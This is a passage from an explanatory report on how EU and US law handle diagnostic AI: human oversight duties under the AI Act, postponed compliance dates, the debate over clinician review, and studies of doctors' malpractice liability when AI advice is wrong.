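Article 14 also mentions automation bias explicitly, requiring developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output. Awareness is a modest safeguard, given that the physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse with flawed advice despite their training. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for diagnoses.

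Neither article expressly requires a warning that a particular patient's data are incomplete, though a developer could reasonably need to include one so that doctors can interpret the output correctly. The FDA's non-binding guidance is more specific on this point than the EU's binding law.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk AI, but only for systems listed in Annex III. It does not cover most diagnostic devices, which are high-risk under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. Annex III does include systems for triaging emergency patients. If a hospital gave a patient low priority because of such a system, the patient could ask what part the AI had played, provided the decision significantly affected them and they considered it harmful to their health.

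EU data protection law gives people a separate right to information about automated decisions, but mainly for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. A diagnosis that a doctor reviews, even cursorily, will usually fall outside that rule.

These duties do not yet apply to diagnostic devices. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems:

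| Type of system | Original date | Amended date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, including emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, including most diagnostic devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to another section of Annex I. Articles 13 and 14 would then no longer apply to them directly, although the Commission could add similar requirements to the rules for devices. Existing device law requires manufacturers to assess their products' safety and provide instructions.

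### The dispute over clinician review

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, published by the BMJ in May 2026) argues that clinician oversight of AI tools shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In its example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and considers it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the warning could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor rejects it, they must document their reasons and reassure the patient, and if the tool was right, the patient's cancer goes untreated and the doctor may be liable for the delay.

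The doctor in this example has to judge both the nodule and the tool, with little time and no way to see how the tool works. Toro-Tobon and colleagues consider it a fragile assumption that clinicians can reliably correct errors in complex AI while caring for patients. They object to making clinicians ultimately responsible for safety when tools such as locally developed risk scores and general-purpose language models often have no regulator.

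The argument is strongest for this unregulated software. A manufacturer and a regulator have at least examined an approved imaging device before a doctor uses it. Software that qualifies for the American exemption skips device review, partly because clinicians are supposed to be able to check it. If they can't, both safeguards are missing. Congress did let the government bring exempt software back under device law if it finds the software reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

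There is also a good case for keeping clinician review. Doctors in the Swedish ECG study corrected about half of the wrong automated diagnoses, which could otherwise have led to treatment. The emergency physicians in the study of intestinal bleeding knew something about their patients that the score did not include. Only someone who talks to the patient can ask about an operation at another hospital. Patients may also want a person who can explain the decision and take their wishes into account.

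These arguments are compatible, because a check that catches half the errors is worth having but is a poor reason to accept software with many errors. But they conflict when a regulator or hospital decides what else to require. If it assumes that doctors will catch nearly everything, it may not pay for testing on local patients or monitor the software after installation. To avoid this, it could measure how many wrong outputs its own clinicians correct and treat the rest as the software's real error rate in use.

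### Who is liable when the advice is wrong?

US courts generally judge malpractice by whether the doctor met the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the same situation. AI advice does not replace this standard. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the standard gives doctors an incentive to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. A doctor who follows unusual AI advice and harms the patient may be liable, while one who rejects it and provides standard care is usually safe from liability, even if the advice would have helped the patient.

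Courts have decided few cases about diagnostic AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which a patient came to harm. The AI had recommended either standard or non-standard treatment, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Accepting advice to give standard treatment reduced the doctor's perceived liability, but rejecting advice to give non-standard treatment offered no similar protection.

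A later experiment came closer to the thyroid dilemma. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about half of the participants sided with the patient if the AI had also missed the bleed, compared with nearly three-quarters if the AI had found it. Participants judged the radiologist less harshly if they also learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

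This suggests that overriding an AI's warning is legally riskier than missing something the AI also missed. A doctor who worries about lawsuits might therefore accept too many warnings and order unnecessary tests, but would have little legal reason to search harder when the AI marks nothing. However, participants in both experiments read short case descriptions in which the patient had already been harmed. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case together, and many claims settle before trial.

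Disclosure can also affect who is liable for an error. Under a doctrine that most US states accept, manufacturers of drugs and medical devices can often meet their duty to warn by informing the doctor, who is then expected to protect the patient. A developer might therefore argue that the doctor was responsible for an error because the software had displayed a note about the missing input. Courts have not settled how far that argument applies to diagnostic software, particularly if the note was one of dozens on the screen. A hospital may also be liable for an employee's negligence or for carelessly choosing or maintaining the software.

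The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets patients claim compensation from a manufacturer for harm caused by a defect without proving negligence. If the software is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume that it was defective or caused the harm, provided the patient shows that this is likely. Claims against doctors still depend on each country's law. The European Commission also proposed a directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025.
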